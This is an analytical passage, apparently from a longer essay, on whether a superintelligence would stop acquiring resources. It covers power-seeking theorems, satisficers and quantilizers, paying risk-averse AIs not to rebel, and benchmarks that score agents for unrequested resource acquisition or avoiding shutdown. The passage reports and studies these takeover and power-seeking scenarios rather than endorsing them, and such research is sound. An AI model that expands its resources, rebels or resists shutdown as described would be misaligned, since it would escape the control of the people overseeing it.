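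The value of extra options can also fall very quickly. In the example with random rewards, an agent that can choose freely among n states has a power of n/(n + 1), which is about 0.990 with a hundred states and 0.995 with two hundred. The agent would still gain from adding the second hundred, but a small loss of reward in getting them would outweigh that gain. A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible is different, because its rewards have no ceiling.

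In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference from the options an agent has to how it will behave. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. This would mean that one could make a dangerous agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

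Thorstad's objection is strong, and it also fits Brown's superintelligence, which moves into a reality of its own design and leaves the Earth alone. Such a mind might have an enormous number of options while using very little matter.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what one could predict about a superintelligence whose desires were chosen at random, with each way the world might turn out assigned a value independently of the others. In a single choice between two acts, the superintelligence would be equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is to gather resources and the other is to leave them alone.

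Gallow does find some weaker tendencies. The superintelligence is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It is also more likely to choose acts that lead to further choices. None of these is the same as gathering resources, and a bias towards further choices doesn't even guarantee self-preservation. In a game Gallow describes, the bias favours playing Russian roulette, which gives the agent the same choice again if it survives, over playing it safe, which ends the game.

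Another of his games is about timing. Each day the superintelligence can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes there are ten possible plans, and only one is to take the first prize. A superintelligence with random desires therefore has a 90 percent chance of waiting on the first day, which keeps its options open by leaving something valuable alone.

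Gallow's even odds depend heavily on the assumption that desires about different outcomes are independent. On that assumption, a world with a trillion paperclips is no more likely to please the superintelligence than a world with a trillion and one, or with none. But goals that people can describe usually have more structure. An agent that wants paperclips will normally prefer more of them, and matter is useful for this kind of goal. Gallow's result is therefore a good reply to the claim that nearly every conceivable goal favours gathering resources, but not to the claim that many goals people might actually give an AI would.

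Some of those goals favour haste but not accumulation. If a superintelligence wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk. Gallow also points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Bostrom's probes partly answer this, since a superintelligence might use them to gain a galaxy with far less effort than a person needs to make a fortune. But as Gallow notes, what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so one can't assume that a more intelligent agent would sacrifice less to gain resources.

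### Evidence from AI agents

Simple AI agents sometimes take more than they need, though not always because it helps them. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys became plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, and in new surroundings it kept cutting as fast as possible until it had destroyed the forest. Both are bad habits left over from training, and the second is self-defeating. They show that an agent might use everything promptly even when its goal gives it good reason to wait.

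Researchers have also begun to test language models that can act on a computer. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places these agents in simulated file systems with tools, company policies and logs, and gives them little encouragement to misbehave. It tests each model in 168 trials. The overall score combines all the tasks, so it does not measure resource gathering separately. The benchmark can also miss rare behaviour, since something that never happened in 168 independent trials could still happen almost 2 percent of the time.

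*SysAdmin* (2026) uses a separate automated judge for resource acquisition, a language model that is given the agent's instructions, commands and reasoning. This context matters because installing monitoring tools on request is quite different from installing them unprompted. The judges tended to flag too much as power-seeking, so the researchers used human ratings to correct for this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines the open model OLMo-3 at different stages of training. It also uses an automated judge, which scores each response from 0 to 1 for unrequested goals such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The scenarios include organising a climate conference.

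The resulting scores are difficult to interpret because hoarding is hard to tell apart from ordinary diligence. An agent that makes three backups may be greedy or merely careful. Researchers could tell more easily if they gave an agent a job that needs a known amount of resources, gave it easy access to much more, and counted what it took. Even then, a result from an hour-long task would be weak evidence about a superintelligence with the resources of a solar system.

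Language models also seem to have values that conflict with taking everything. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no, on the grounds that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is only modest evidence against the assumption that an AI would pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm, because a model's answers don't always match its behaviour.

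### Acquiring and acquiring at once

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would do so to the point of catastrophe. He gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He hopes to receive his salary each month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

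Some goals give more reason to hurry than others. In the cancer example, which Thorstad takes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the reason to hurry is that someone dies of cancer every few seconds. A superintelligence that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, no matter how long it took, would lose only the resources that disappeared while it waited. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a century's delay would waste roughly one fifty-millionth of its remaining output. That loss is a reason to start early, but almost any other consideration could outweigh it. The threat of a rival taking the resources first would be a much stronger reason to hurry.

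A superintelligence can also take control of matter long before using it. Bostrom expected most superintelligences without rivals to want unlimited resources, but he described the settlement of the universe as gradual. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so a mind that wanted them would have to send probes fairly early, and it might spread at close to the speed of light. It might still leave most of what it owned untouched. It would have much less reason to take apart a planet that no one else could claim, because rebuilding the planet for one purpose would make it harder to use for another.

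## Whether a superintelligence could have enough

The argument for taking everything promptly depends on an agent always having some use for more. In Clemmensen's 1996 scenario, a breakthrough would remove that use and end a superintelligence's pursuit of computing power. He didn't say what the breakthrough would be. If the superintelligence wanted computing power to answer some question, the breakthrough might be the answer. It might also be a discovery that led the superintelligence to replace its goals. Clemmensen expected a superintelligence to control its own development, and he doubted that its initial goals would matter much in the end.

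A breakthrough that came early enough might spare the Earth as well as other stars, but nobody knows how much computing it would take.

Clemmensen was replying to Tim Robbins (1996), in *Darwinian Extropy*. Robbins, an economist, thought an insatiable appetite for resources was possible but unlikely. He pointed out that Maasai tribesmen don't struggle to become New York stockbrokers, although stockbrokers have more resources and live longer. People do often want much less than they could get, but some become stockbrokers, and Hanson made much the same point about superintelligences. He wrote that even if most parts of a mind lost interest in computing, some would surely want more, and some would value exploration for its own sake.

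Sandberg gave a physical reason to expect such disagreements. Signals take so long to cross a solar system that a mind spread across it would have to give its parts a lot of independence. Light takes about eight hours to cross the orbit of Neptune, or roughly 950 years of thought at a million times human speed. The whole mind might decide that it had grown enough while its parts kept growing, much as the brain's hunger centres can keep driving a person to eat after they have decided to stop. Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence would probably control its own architecture, so it needn't resemble a human mind in this respect. It could, for example, give every part the same stopping rule in advance. Sandberg's objection therefore applies most strongly to a mind that grew without planning for when it would want to stop.

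### Completed goals, diminishing value and satisficing

People who say that a superintelligence might have enough can mean several things. One is that its goal can be completed. If it wants ten paperclips and nothing else, it has everything it wants once it has ten.

Another possibility is that the value of resources rises ever more slowly. Such a mind always prefers more, but how much it can still gain depends on whether the value has a ceiling. If value rises with the logarithm of resources, each doubling adds the same amount, so a mind with a billion stars gains as much from a second billion as a mind with one star gains from a second star. If value is instead 1 − e^(−w), where w is the amount of resources in some unit, ten units bring the mind within 0.005 percent of the ceiling, and all the galaxies in reach can add no more than that.

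Satisficing is a way of choosing, and someone who satisfices can still want any amount. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in 1956 for setting a target and taking an option that meets it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes his idea as a theory of decisions under limited resources. Someone who sells a house to the first bidder above $300,000 is satisficing, even though they would have preferred $350,000.

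Writers often confuse satisficing with maximising that takes the effort of searching into account. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) adapts Simon's idea to AI agents by putting a penalty on planning, so that each agent stops when the gain from further planning no longer exceeds the penalty. An agent that works out the best moment to stop is still maximising, and it will plan for longer if the penalty falls. Simon's house seller would accept the same bid even if looking for other buyers became easier.

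### The demand for certainty

The usual objection to limited wants is that a mind can never be certain it has satisfied them. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could still use extra energy to make sure the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

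Suppose a superintelligence values a red car at 1 and a car of any other colour at 0, and there is a 99 percent chance that its car is red. With more resources, it could check the paint, correct any mistake and raise the chance to 99.99 percent. Its expected value would rise from 0.99 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0099. If it places no value on avoiding the effort, it should do this and then continue to 99.9999 percent for a further gain of 0.000099. If it values avoiding the effort at more than 0.0099, it should stop at 99 percent.

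Even a tiny penalty eventually stops the process, but how soon depends on how quickly effort removes doubt. If each check carries a penalty of 10⁻²⁰ and removes 99 percent of the remaining doubt, the superintelligence stops after nine checks. If it instead has to double its resources each time it halves the doubt, starting from one unit with a penalty of 10⁻²⁰ per unit, it expands to a billion units before it stops. Checking the colour of a car is probably more like the first case, while guarding it against unknown visitors from other galaxies may be more like the second.

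It is less obvious why a superintelligence would limit its effort. People save energy because they have other uses for it, but a mind that cares only about a red car has none. Its reason would have to be another goal, a penalty for effort built in by its designers, or the danger that the effort itself does harm. If it already has a 99 percent chance of having the car, a precaution with a 2 percent chance of destroying the car is worse than stopping, however well the precaution works otherwise. The objection is therefore correct for a mind with one goal and perfectly safe ways to pursue it, but real precautions carry some risk.

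The same page argues that a mind with many goals will never have enough if even one of them can't be fully satisfied. People want only so much oxygen, but their wish to improve the world has no obvious limit, so their wants as a whole have no limit either. A complicated mind probably would have at least one such goal, but it would also be more likely to have a goal that expansion would damage. A mind that mildly wanted more diamonds but strongly wanted the planets left alone might mine a few asteroids and then stop.

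A ceiling also has to be low enough to affect the AI's choices. In the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon presented work, mostly by Carl Shulman, on an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 percent chance of the whole. If the maximum would fill the universe, the AI values the 10 percent chance a hundred billion times as much as the guaranteed trillionth.

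If the maximum is far higher still, the AI may bet all its resources on unlikely possibilities in physics. A 10⁻²⁰ chance that wormholes lead to room for 10²⁰⁰ copies is worth 10¹⁸⁰ copies on average, far more than ordinary matter could provide. Salamon noted that such an AI might still accept a modest share of the universe, because doubling its matter wouldn't double the chance that its physics experiments succeed.

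### Satisficers that become maximisers

Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficing is weak protection against the demand for certainty in an agent that can rewrite itself, even though a satisficer can accept 99 percent as good enough. His example is an agent that is content once it expects at least nine paperclips, such as when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. It could look for a plan that meets this target, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. A maximiser's expected number of paperclips is at least as high, so becoming one meets the target whenever staying a satisficer would. For an agent good at rewriting itself, this may also be the easiest plan to find.

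This shows that a satisficer might become a maximiser, but it does not support the title's claim that a satisficer would want to. If both plans meet the target, the satisficer has no reason to prefer either. Armstrong acknowledged in the comments that it would need some way to break ties, and a designer could have it choose the plan that changes least.

A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally needs an expected prize of nine paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize would be 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected prize to nine. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game begins. She could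 also avoid the problem by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. She would then act like a maximiser in this game, but could still settle for less than the maximum in games where several strategies met her target.

The argument also depends on what the limit applies to. Armstrong's agent sets a target for the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that gives no value to any paperclip after the ninth would reject this gamble and make nine. A paperclip maximiser would be a bad replacement for the second agent because it would take the gamble.

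*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes agents that use safety criteria to choose among plans whose expected results fall within a target range. The range's upper limit gives an agent much less reason to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot it. But a gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous result can still have an average result within the range, so the safety criteria have to exclude such gambles.

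A satisficer could also expand without changing itself. Another commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a simple way to meet a target is often to build a helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may keep gathering them after the target is met. This seems the more practical danger. A superintelligence with a target of one asteroid's worth of metal might release self-replicating miners and then have no reason to recall them.

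### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1 percent.

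Picking from the top 1 percent makes any action at most a hundred times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most a hundred times as high. If a person would do something disastrous once in a billion tries, the quantilizer would do it at most once in ten million. It might therefore leave the planets alone even if dismantling them scored highest, because people hardly ever do anything that would lead to that. It would also be unlikely to build a maximiser, if doing so was rare in the base distribution.

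The guarantee weakens with repetition. An agent that runs a one-in-ten-million risk with each action has about a 63 percent chance of disaster over ten million actions, and a fast mind could take that many quickly. If the base distribution includes only what people would do, the quantilizer may not be much of a superintelligence. If it gives equal weight to every possible action, the protection largely disappears. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends its theorems to quantilizers of this second type.

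*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Rewriting itself as a maximiser might be rare in the base distribution, but software upgrades are common, and the ones with the best expected results could easily be those that make it optimise harder. One of the people who proposed AIs with limited wants in 2026 wrote in Forethought's newsletter that training a quantilizer is still an open problem.

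### Training AIs to want less

That proposal, from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), is to train AIs so that each additional resource is worth less to them and the total value has a ceiling. In its main example, an AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, and a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promised if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate for a promised payment of x dollars if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5. A payment of $394 is enough, or about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year.

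A guaranteed $394 gives this AI 98 percent of the value it could get from any fortune, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 98 percent. The ceiling makes it cautious about risking what it has, but wouldn't stop it from taking the universe if success were certain. Forethought accepts that payments won't restrain extremely powerful AIs, and recommends paying earlier systems. It also reports experiments in which language models learned risk aversion from small gambles, and this carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones.

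Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, also from 2026, suggests finding out what an AI wants and giving it the things that are easy to provide, such as a high score on each task. It compares this to feeding people so that they don't have to steal. But someone who is no longer hungry has more time for other ambitions, and the same could be true of an AI. If 90 percent of its wants are easy to satisfy and 10 percent are ambitious, satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones to determine what it does.

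A ceiling on reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simple agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs that grew over time, and they earned reward by relieving them. They could earn at most 0.75 this way per attempt, which was less than the reward for finishing the task. In some training runs, agents also had a button that reset their needs. The best strategy was then to press the button once or twice and finish the task, but only 2 of 80 runs with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

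With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, the agents did the task again in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. These agents failed to learn a good strategy and behaved almost randomly, so the result is weak evidence about a superintelligence that plans well. It does show that the ceiling on a reward is not always enough to predict how an agent trained on it will behave.

### Bounds, costs and insurance

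A low ceiling on its goal and a small penalty for effort may still not stop a mind from seeking more resources if it has to protect what it has achieved. Some goals need far more protection than others. A theorem, once proved, stays proved, but a mind that wants a car to stay red until the end of time has to guard against every future threat to it. Those threats include aliens that might arrive in a million years, so the mind might want distant galaxies to defend the car.

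The risks of protecting the car can outweigh the benefits, though. If hostile aliens have a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching the car, a perfect defence adds at most a millionth to the expected value. A fleet of self-replicating defenders with a one-in-100,000 chance of turning on their maker would make things worse. The mind should then guard the car more modestly, or not at all. If it expected strong rivals, taking a galaxy could easily be the better choice by the same calculation.

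A superintelligence would therefore stop expanding if it could fully achieve its goal with the resources it already had, if it counted further effort as a loss, and if its success needed little protection. A mind that wanted a proof of one theorem and preferred not to use extra energy would meet all of these conditions. It might still need a great deal of computing to find the proof, and the Earth would be the most convenient source of material to start with.

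## Leisure, boredom and loss of purpose as reasons to stop

A superintelligence that still had a use for more matter might stop gathering it because it would rather do something else. People often make this choice, as when they turn down overtime to go fishing even though they would like the money. Leisure in this sense is any activity that an agent values for its own sake and that takes time or attention it could have spent on expansion. It need not be restful, so a mind that spent a thousand years composing music for pleasure would be at leisure. Sitting idle while waiting for a shipment of ore would not count.

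### How people choose between work and leisure

Economists usually model the choice between work and leisure with a fixed number of hours, T. A person works h hours at an hourly wage w, which pays for w × h of consumption, and has T − h hours left for leisure. They pick the h that gives the combination of consumption and leisure they like best.

A higher wage affects this choice in two opposite ways. Each hour of leisure now means giving up more consumption, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect), but the person can also afford more leisure, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). The result depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Someone who wants a fixed amount of goods works half as long when the wage doubles, while someone who gains equally from every doubling of consumption works the same hours at any wage. Because hours seemed stable while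 incomes kept rising, economists had usually assumed that the two effects cancel out, according to the World Economic Forum's *How much will you work in the future?* (2016).

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) expected the income effect to easily outweigh the substitution effect. He predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise fourfold to eightfold in a hundred years, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which come from wanting to be above their neighbours. He thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that their relative needs might be insatiable.

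Keynes also worried about loss of purpose. Evolution had shaped people for the struggle to survive, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" once that struggle ended. His fifteen-hour week was partly a remedy, since he thought most people would need a little work to be content.

Keynes was right about growth but, so far, wrong about working hours. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that American output per person was on course to rise eightfold by 2029. The full-time working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then stopped falling. Friedman mainly blames inequality. The median family's income grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 percent a year afterwards, so most families never received the wealth that Keynes expected them to spend on free time.

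The United States is unusual, though. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) found that across countries and over long periods, hours fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year, which halves them in about 150 years. They explain this with an income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect. At that rate a 47-hour week would take about 250 years to shrink to 15 hours, so Keynes may have been right that hours would fall but wrong about how fast. German workers' average hours fell from 1,666 a year in 1985 to 1,396 in 2016, while Americans' fell only from 1,882 to 1,822, according to OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). These averages include part-time workers, so a rise in part-time work could account for some of the German decline.

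A superintelligence without rivals might take more leisure than people have. Inequality wouldn't keep it working, because it would receive everything it produced, and it would have no neighbours to outdo. But even in countries where working hours fell steadily, they fell much more slowly than productivity rose, so output kept growing. Suppose productivity per hour rises by 2 percent a year while hours fall at Boppart and Krusell's rate, and this relationship holds at any level of wealth. A mind a trillion times as productive as a worker of 1930 would then work about five minutes a week and produce well over a billion times as much. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they show that a strong taste for leisure is compatible with enormous growth.

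### Resting while machines work

The economists' model also assumes that a person's own time is the only source of income. But someone who lives off investments can already fish every day while their wealth grows. Leisure competes with expansion only when attention is scarce, and a superintelligence could rest and expand at the same time by building self-replicating machines and leaving them to work, or by making a copy of itself that enjoyed mining. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences wouldn't get bored, because they could hand dull tasks to simple subprocesses.

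Supervising its machines might take a superintelligence very little time. Suppose it thinks a million times as fast as a human and spends one hour of clock time a year checking its factories. In that hour it has about 114 subjective years to look for problems, and more than 99.98 percent of its time is free.

Some kinds of leisure would even give a superintelligence a reason to expand. If its hobby were simulating alternative histories, it would want as much computronium as it could get, far more than it would need to sit by a lake.

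Delegation works less well if the mind can't trust its machines. Suppose it thinks a million times faster than a human and insists on inspecting every factory once a year, spending one subjective second on each. If it started with one factory, inspections would take up all of its time after about 45 doublings. Turning Mercury into 1,000-tonne factories takes 58 doublings, so the mind would run out of time with almost all of the planet still intact. It could make copies of itself to help, but then it would have to trust the copies. An exact copy might be easier to trust than a new kind of machine, at least until the copy and the original had had different experiences for a while.

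Some activities also lose their value when someone else does them. A climber wants to climb the mountain herself, not send a robot up it, and a mind that enjoyed exploring might want to visit each star itself. It would then expand no faster than it could travel.

A mind that values an untouched world can't reconcile leisure with expansion by delegating the work. Someone who loves walking in a wild valley doesn't want a mine there, no matter who runs it. This is the strongest argument that leisure would stop expansion, but it protects only the places the mind cares about, so a mind that loved Saturn's rings might still take Jupiter apart.

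### Yudkowsky's list of 1998

*Singularity Analysis* lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone or have only limited contact with it. Yudkowsky took many of them from science fiction and rated their likelihood in words. The table shows those most relevant to whether a superintelligence would stop or go away.

| Reason | What would happen | Rating in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
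| Leakage | Superintelligences find this universe inhospitable and easy to escape, so they leave | moderate probability |
| Life is meaningless | A superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value and falls inactive | moderate probability |
| The Embrace of Tides | Superintelligences prefer strong gravity and move to neutron stars and black holes | slightly plausible |
| The Pause | People with advanced nanotechnology halt progress for a thousand years | very slightly plausible |
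| Weird motivations | Superintelligences keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans gave them | very slightly plausible |
| In silence and quiet | Wisdom leads superintelligences to leave others alone | not plausible |

If the superintelligence left the universe ("leakage"), the Singularity would be very short from a human point of view, because the superintelligence would be gone before it had rebuilt much. But known physics offers no way out of the universe, so a moderate probability seems too high. An escape might also do a lot of damage. *RE: The Major League Extinction Challenge* (Brown, 1999) quotes Yudkowsky's speculation from July 1999 that leaving might require an event on the scale of a supernova. The Embrace of Tides, an idea from the novelist David Brin, resembles Brown's claim that a fast mind would migrate to a neutron star. Yudkowsky pointed out that Brin never explained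 why anyone would want to live there.

The idea that a superintelligence might stop because "life is meaningless" depends on a theory about goals. Yudkowsky believed in 1998 that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would find them. He thought an AI would start with interim goals, its best guesses about what is worth doing, and replace them once it found the answers. Any goals its programmers had imposed would fade as it became more intelligent. He gave an 85 percent chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to override imposed ones. If the AI discovered that nothing was worth doing, it would have no goals left.

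Doubt alone wouldn't have this effect. Suppose an AI is 99 percent sure that nothing matters and 1 percent sure that knowledge does. If nothing matters, all of its options are worth zero, so that possibility gives it no reason to choose one over another. The AI therefore bases its decisions on the remaining 1 percent, and pursues knowledge exactly as it would if it were certain that knowledge matters. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to explain why he didn't worry about the possibility. The collapse therefore requires complete certainty that nothing matters, which a careful reasoner might never reach. An AI that did reach it might first have turned the solar system into computers to work on the question.

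Even a superintelligence that was certain all goals had zero value wouldn't obviously stop, because stopping would be worth no more than carrying on. In the passage that Brown quoted, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea what would happen if a superintelligence's goals collapsed. He had designed his own AI to fall inactive in that case so that it would shut down gracefully. Brown added that a civilisation that shut down in this way would leave its automatic machinery running, much of which would probably be sentient. Self-replicating miners might go on taking planets apart for a mind that no longer had any goals. He and Yudkowsky were discussing what could destroy an advanced civilisation, and Brown thought this scenario too contrived to happen.

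In *Re: CHAT: Great Brains*, posted to the list two years later, J. R. Molloy (2001) similarly argued that a mature intelligence would understand eternal recurrence, Nietzsche's idea that everything that happens has already happened infinitely many times. It would see no point in simulating things that the universe repeats anyway, and would conclude that further evolution was futile. Molloy thought this explained why nobody had seen a greater brain than ours.

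The conclusion doesn't follow, even if everything recurs. A good meal is no worse because someone ate the same meal long ago. A mind that wanted to increase the total amount of good in an infinite universe might have more trouble, because adding to an infinite total doesn't make it larger. But it couldn't reduce the total either, so it would have no more reason to stop than to continue.

Yudkowsky later gave up the theory that intelligence leads to the right goals. He still allowed for an objective morality in 2002, but in their 2025 book he and Soares assume that a superintelligence could want almost anything. This is roughly what he had called "weird motivations" and considered very unlikely. Without the old theory, "Life is meaningless" loses most of its support, since a mind that wants paperclips doesn't need to believe that paperclips matter objectively. The change doesn't undermine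 Leakage, because it depends mainly on physics and on what the mind finds comfortable.

Non-interference is more plausible if a superintelligence can have almost any goal. In 1998 Yudkowsky dismissed it as the stereotype of the wise hermit, arguing that superintelligences would either care about humanity and remake the world accordingly, or not care and ignore humanity. This leaves out a mind that cares about people and therefore wants them to run their own affairs, which someone could in principle build. It wouldn't give up much by leaving the Earth alone, since the Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets and receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Non-interference might therefore save the Earth without slowing down the conversion of anything else.

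The Pause doesn't depend on a superintelligence's goals because people would impose it before one existed. In Yudkowsky's version, a group that gets nanotechnology far ahead of everyone else confiscates all other advanced technology and declares a thousand-year holiday, during which nobody ages or becomes superintelligent. He doubted that programming nanotechnology would be easy enough to give one group so much control. Such a pause would delay the Singularity but not slow it once it began.

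### Boredom

A mind that kept its goals might still run out of interesting things to do. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2006) imagined that his laboratory finished a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and left it running while everyone went to celebrate. If the AI thought a million times as fast as a person, it would live through more than 8,200 subjective years before they returned at noon on Monday. Kuipers thought it would very probably have gone insane from boredom by then, which was why he did not worry much about the Singularity. He allowed that it might instead find ways to amuse and educate itself, perhaps by creating others like it for company, and that it could then be beyond human understanding by the end of the weekend.

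A person locked in an empty room for 8,200 years would surely go mad, but the AI would do so only if it had something like human boredom, which intelligence doesn't require. Boredom is useful to people because it pushes them to stop repeating themselves and look for something new. It would probably push a bored AI to expand, since the obvious cure for being stuck in one computer is to get out. An AI that did go mad would not necessarily become inactive.

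Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, tried to show that a superintelligence need never run out of fun. He looked for one activity that people would recognise as fun and that would never end, and chose solving complex new problems. But cleverer minds get bored faster. A person who has solved a Rubik's cube may find a four-dimensional version fascinating, while a much cleverer mind sees the same puzzle again.

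Yudkowsky's answer was that greater intelligence opens up new problems faster than it exhausts the old ones. Humans tire of puzzles that could occupy an ape for years, but they have mathematics and chess instead. He guessed from this that the supply of interesting problems grows exponentially as intelligence rises steadily. The number of possible problems does grow exponentially with the length of their descriptions, because each extra binary digit doubles it. But most of the longer problems might be dull, and the step from apes to humans is only one example. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no mathematical theory of which problems a mind could understand or enjoy.

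If the guess is right, a mind could avoid boredom with very little growth. Suppose each step up in intelligence doubles the supply of interesting problems, and the mind uses them up at a constant rate. Twenty more steps would make the supply last about a million times as long, say a billion years instead of a thousand. Nobody knows how much computing power each step needs. If each needs a fixed amount, a modest computer could be enough. If each needs twice as much as the last, twenty steps would need about a million times the original computing power, and avoiding boredom would be a strong reason to expand.

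A mind that can edit itself has an easier solution, which is to remove its capacity for boredom. It could then happily carve table legs for a thousand years, an example Yudkowsky took from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. He thought this and direct stimulation of the pleasure centre were poor ways to live, and suggested attaching emotions such as suspense and satisfaction to the stages of solving new problems. He also thought a mind could reasonably switch off boredom with its own low-level workings, just as people don't get tired of processing what they see. But his objection to endless carving is a value judgement that a superintelligence might not share. A mind that was perfectly happy carving would have little reason to gather more matter than it needed to continue and to protect its workshop.

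### What AI models do without a task

Researchers have recently begun to leave AI models alone to see what they do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six leading models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and kept its notes from one cycle to the next.

In seven of the eighteen runs, the agent invented a project and worked on it. One agent designed an algorithm based on the chemical trails of ants, wrote the code and found four bugs in it. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself, for example by trying to predict its own next action. In the remaining seven, it mostly philosophised about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run.

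No agent asked for greater abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is some evidence against an automatic drive to expand, but the agents had few means of expanding and only ten cycles to try. They also couldn't easily rest, because Szeider's system restarted them after every response and the instructions described them as designed for continuous exploration.

Anthropic had found an even stronger tendency towards philosophy in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It connected two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and reported the results in the model's May 2025 system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of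 cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The researcher who set up the conversations recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them followed this path.

Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor, and it looks a little like the mature mind that sees no point in doing anything more. But when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before they reached the bliss or the silence, so the later stages may come largely from having to keep talking with nothing left to say. Two copies of one model also share habits and can reinforce them. Automated safety tests are more relevant because they gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The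 model drifted into the same state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of those conversations, so it sometimes abandoned what it was supposed to be doing.

Other companies' models can also reach the spiritual stages. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached them in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the stages, so the result depends partly on its judgement.

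Many models get very little done when they have real work in front of them but no instructions, and this looks more like waiting for instructions than enjoying free time. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) put ten mostly small or older models into simulated public offices, with files about matters such as a city budget or hospital staffing. In 80 percent of 1,800 runs without a definite task, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached the limit on turns or time. Agents rarely rested, and spent most of their turns reading files, often ones they had already read. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. When the researchers asked for a short summary instead, 86 percent of runs produced something.

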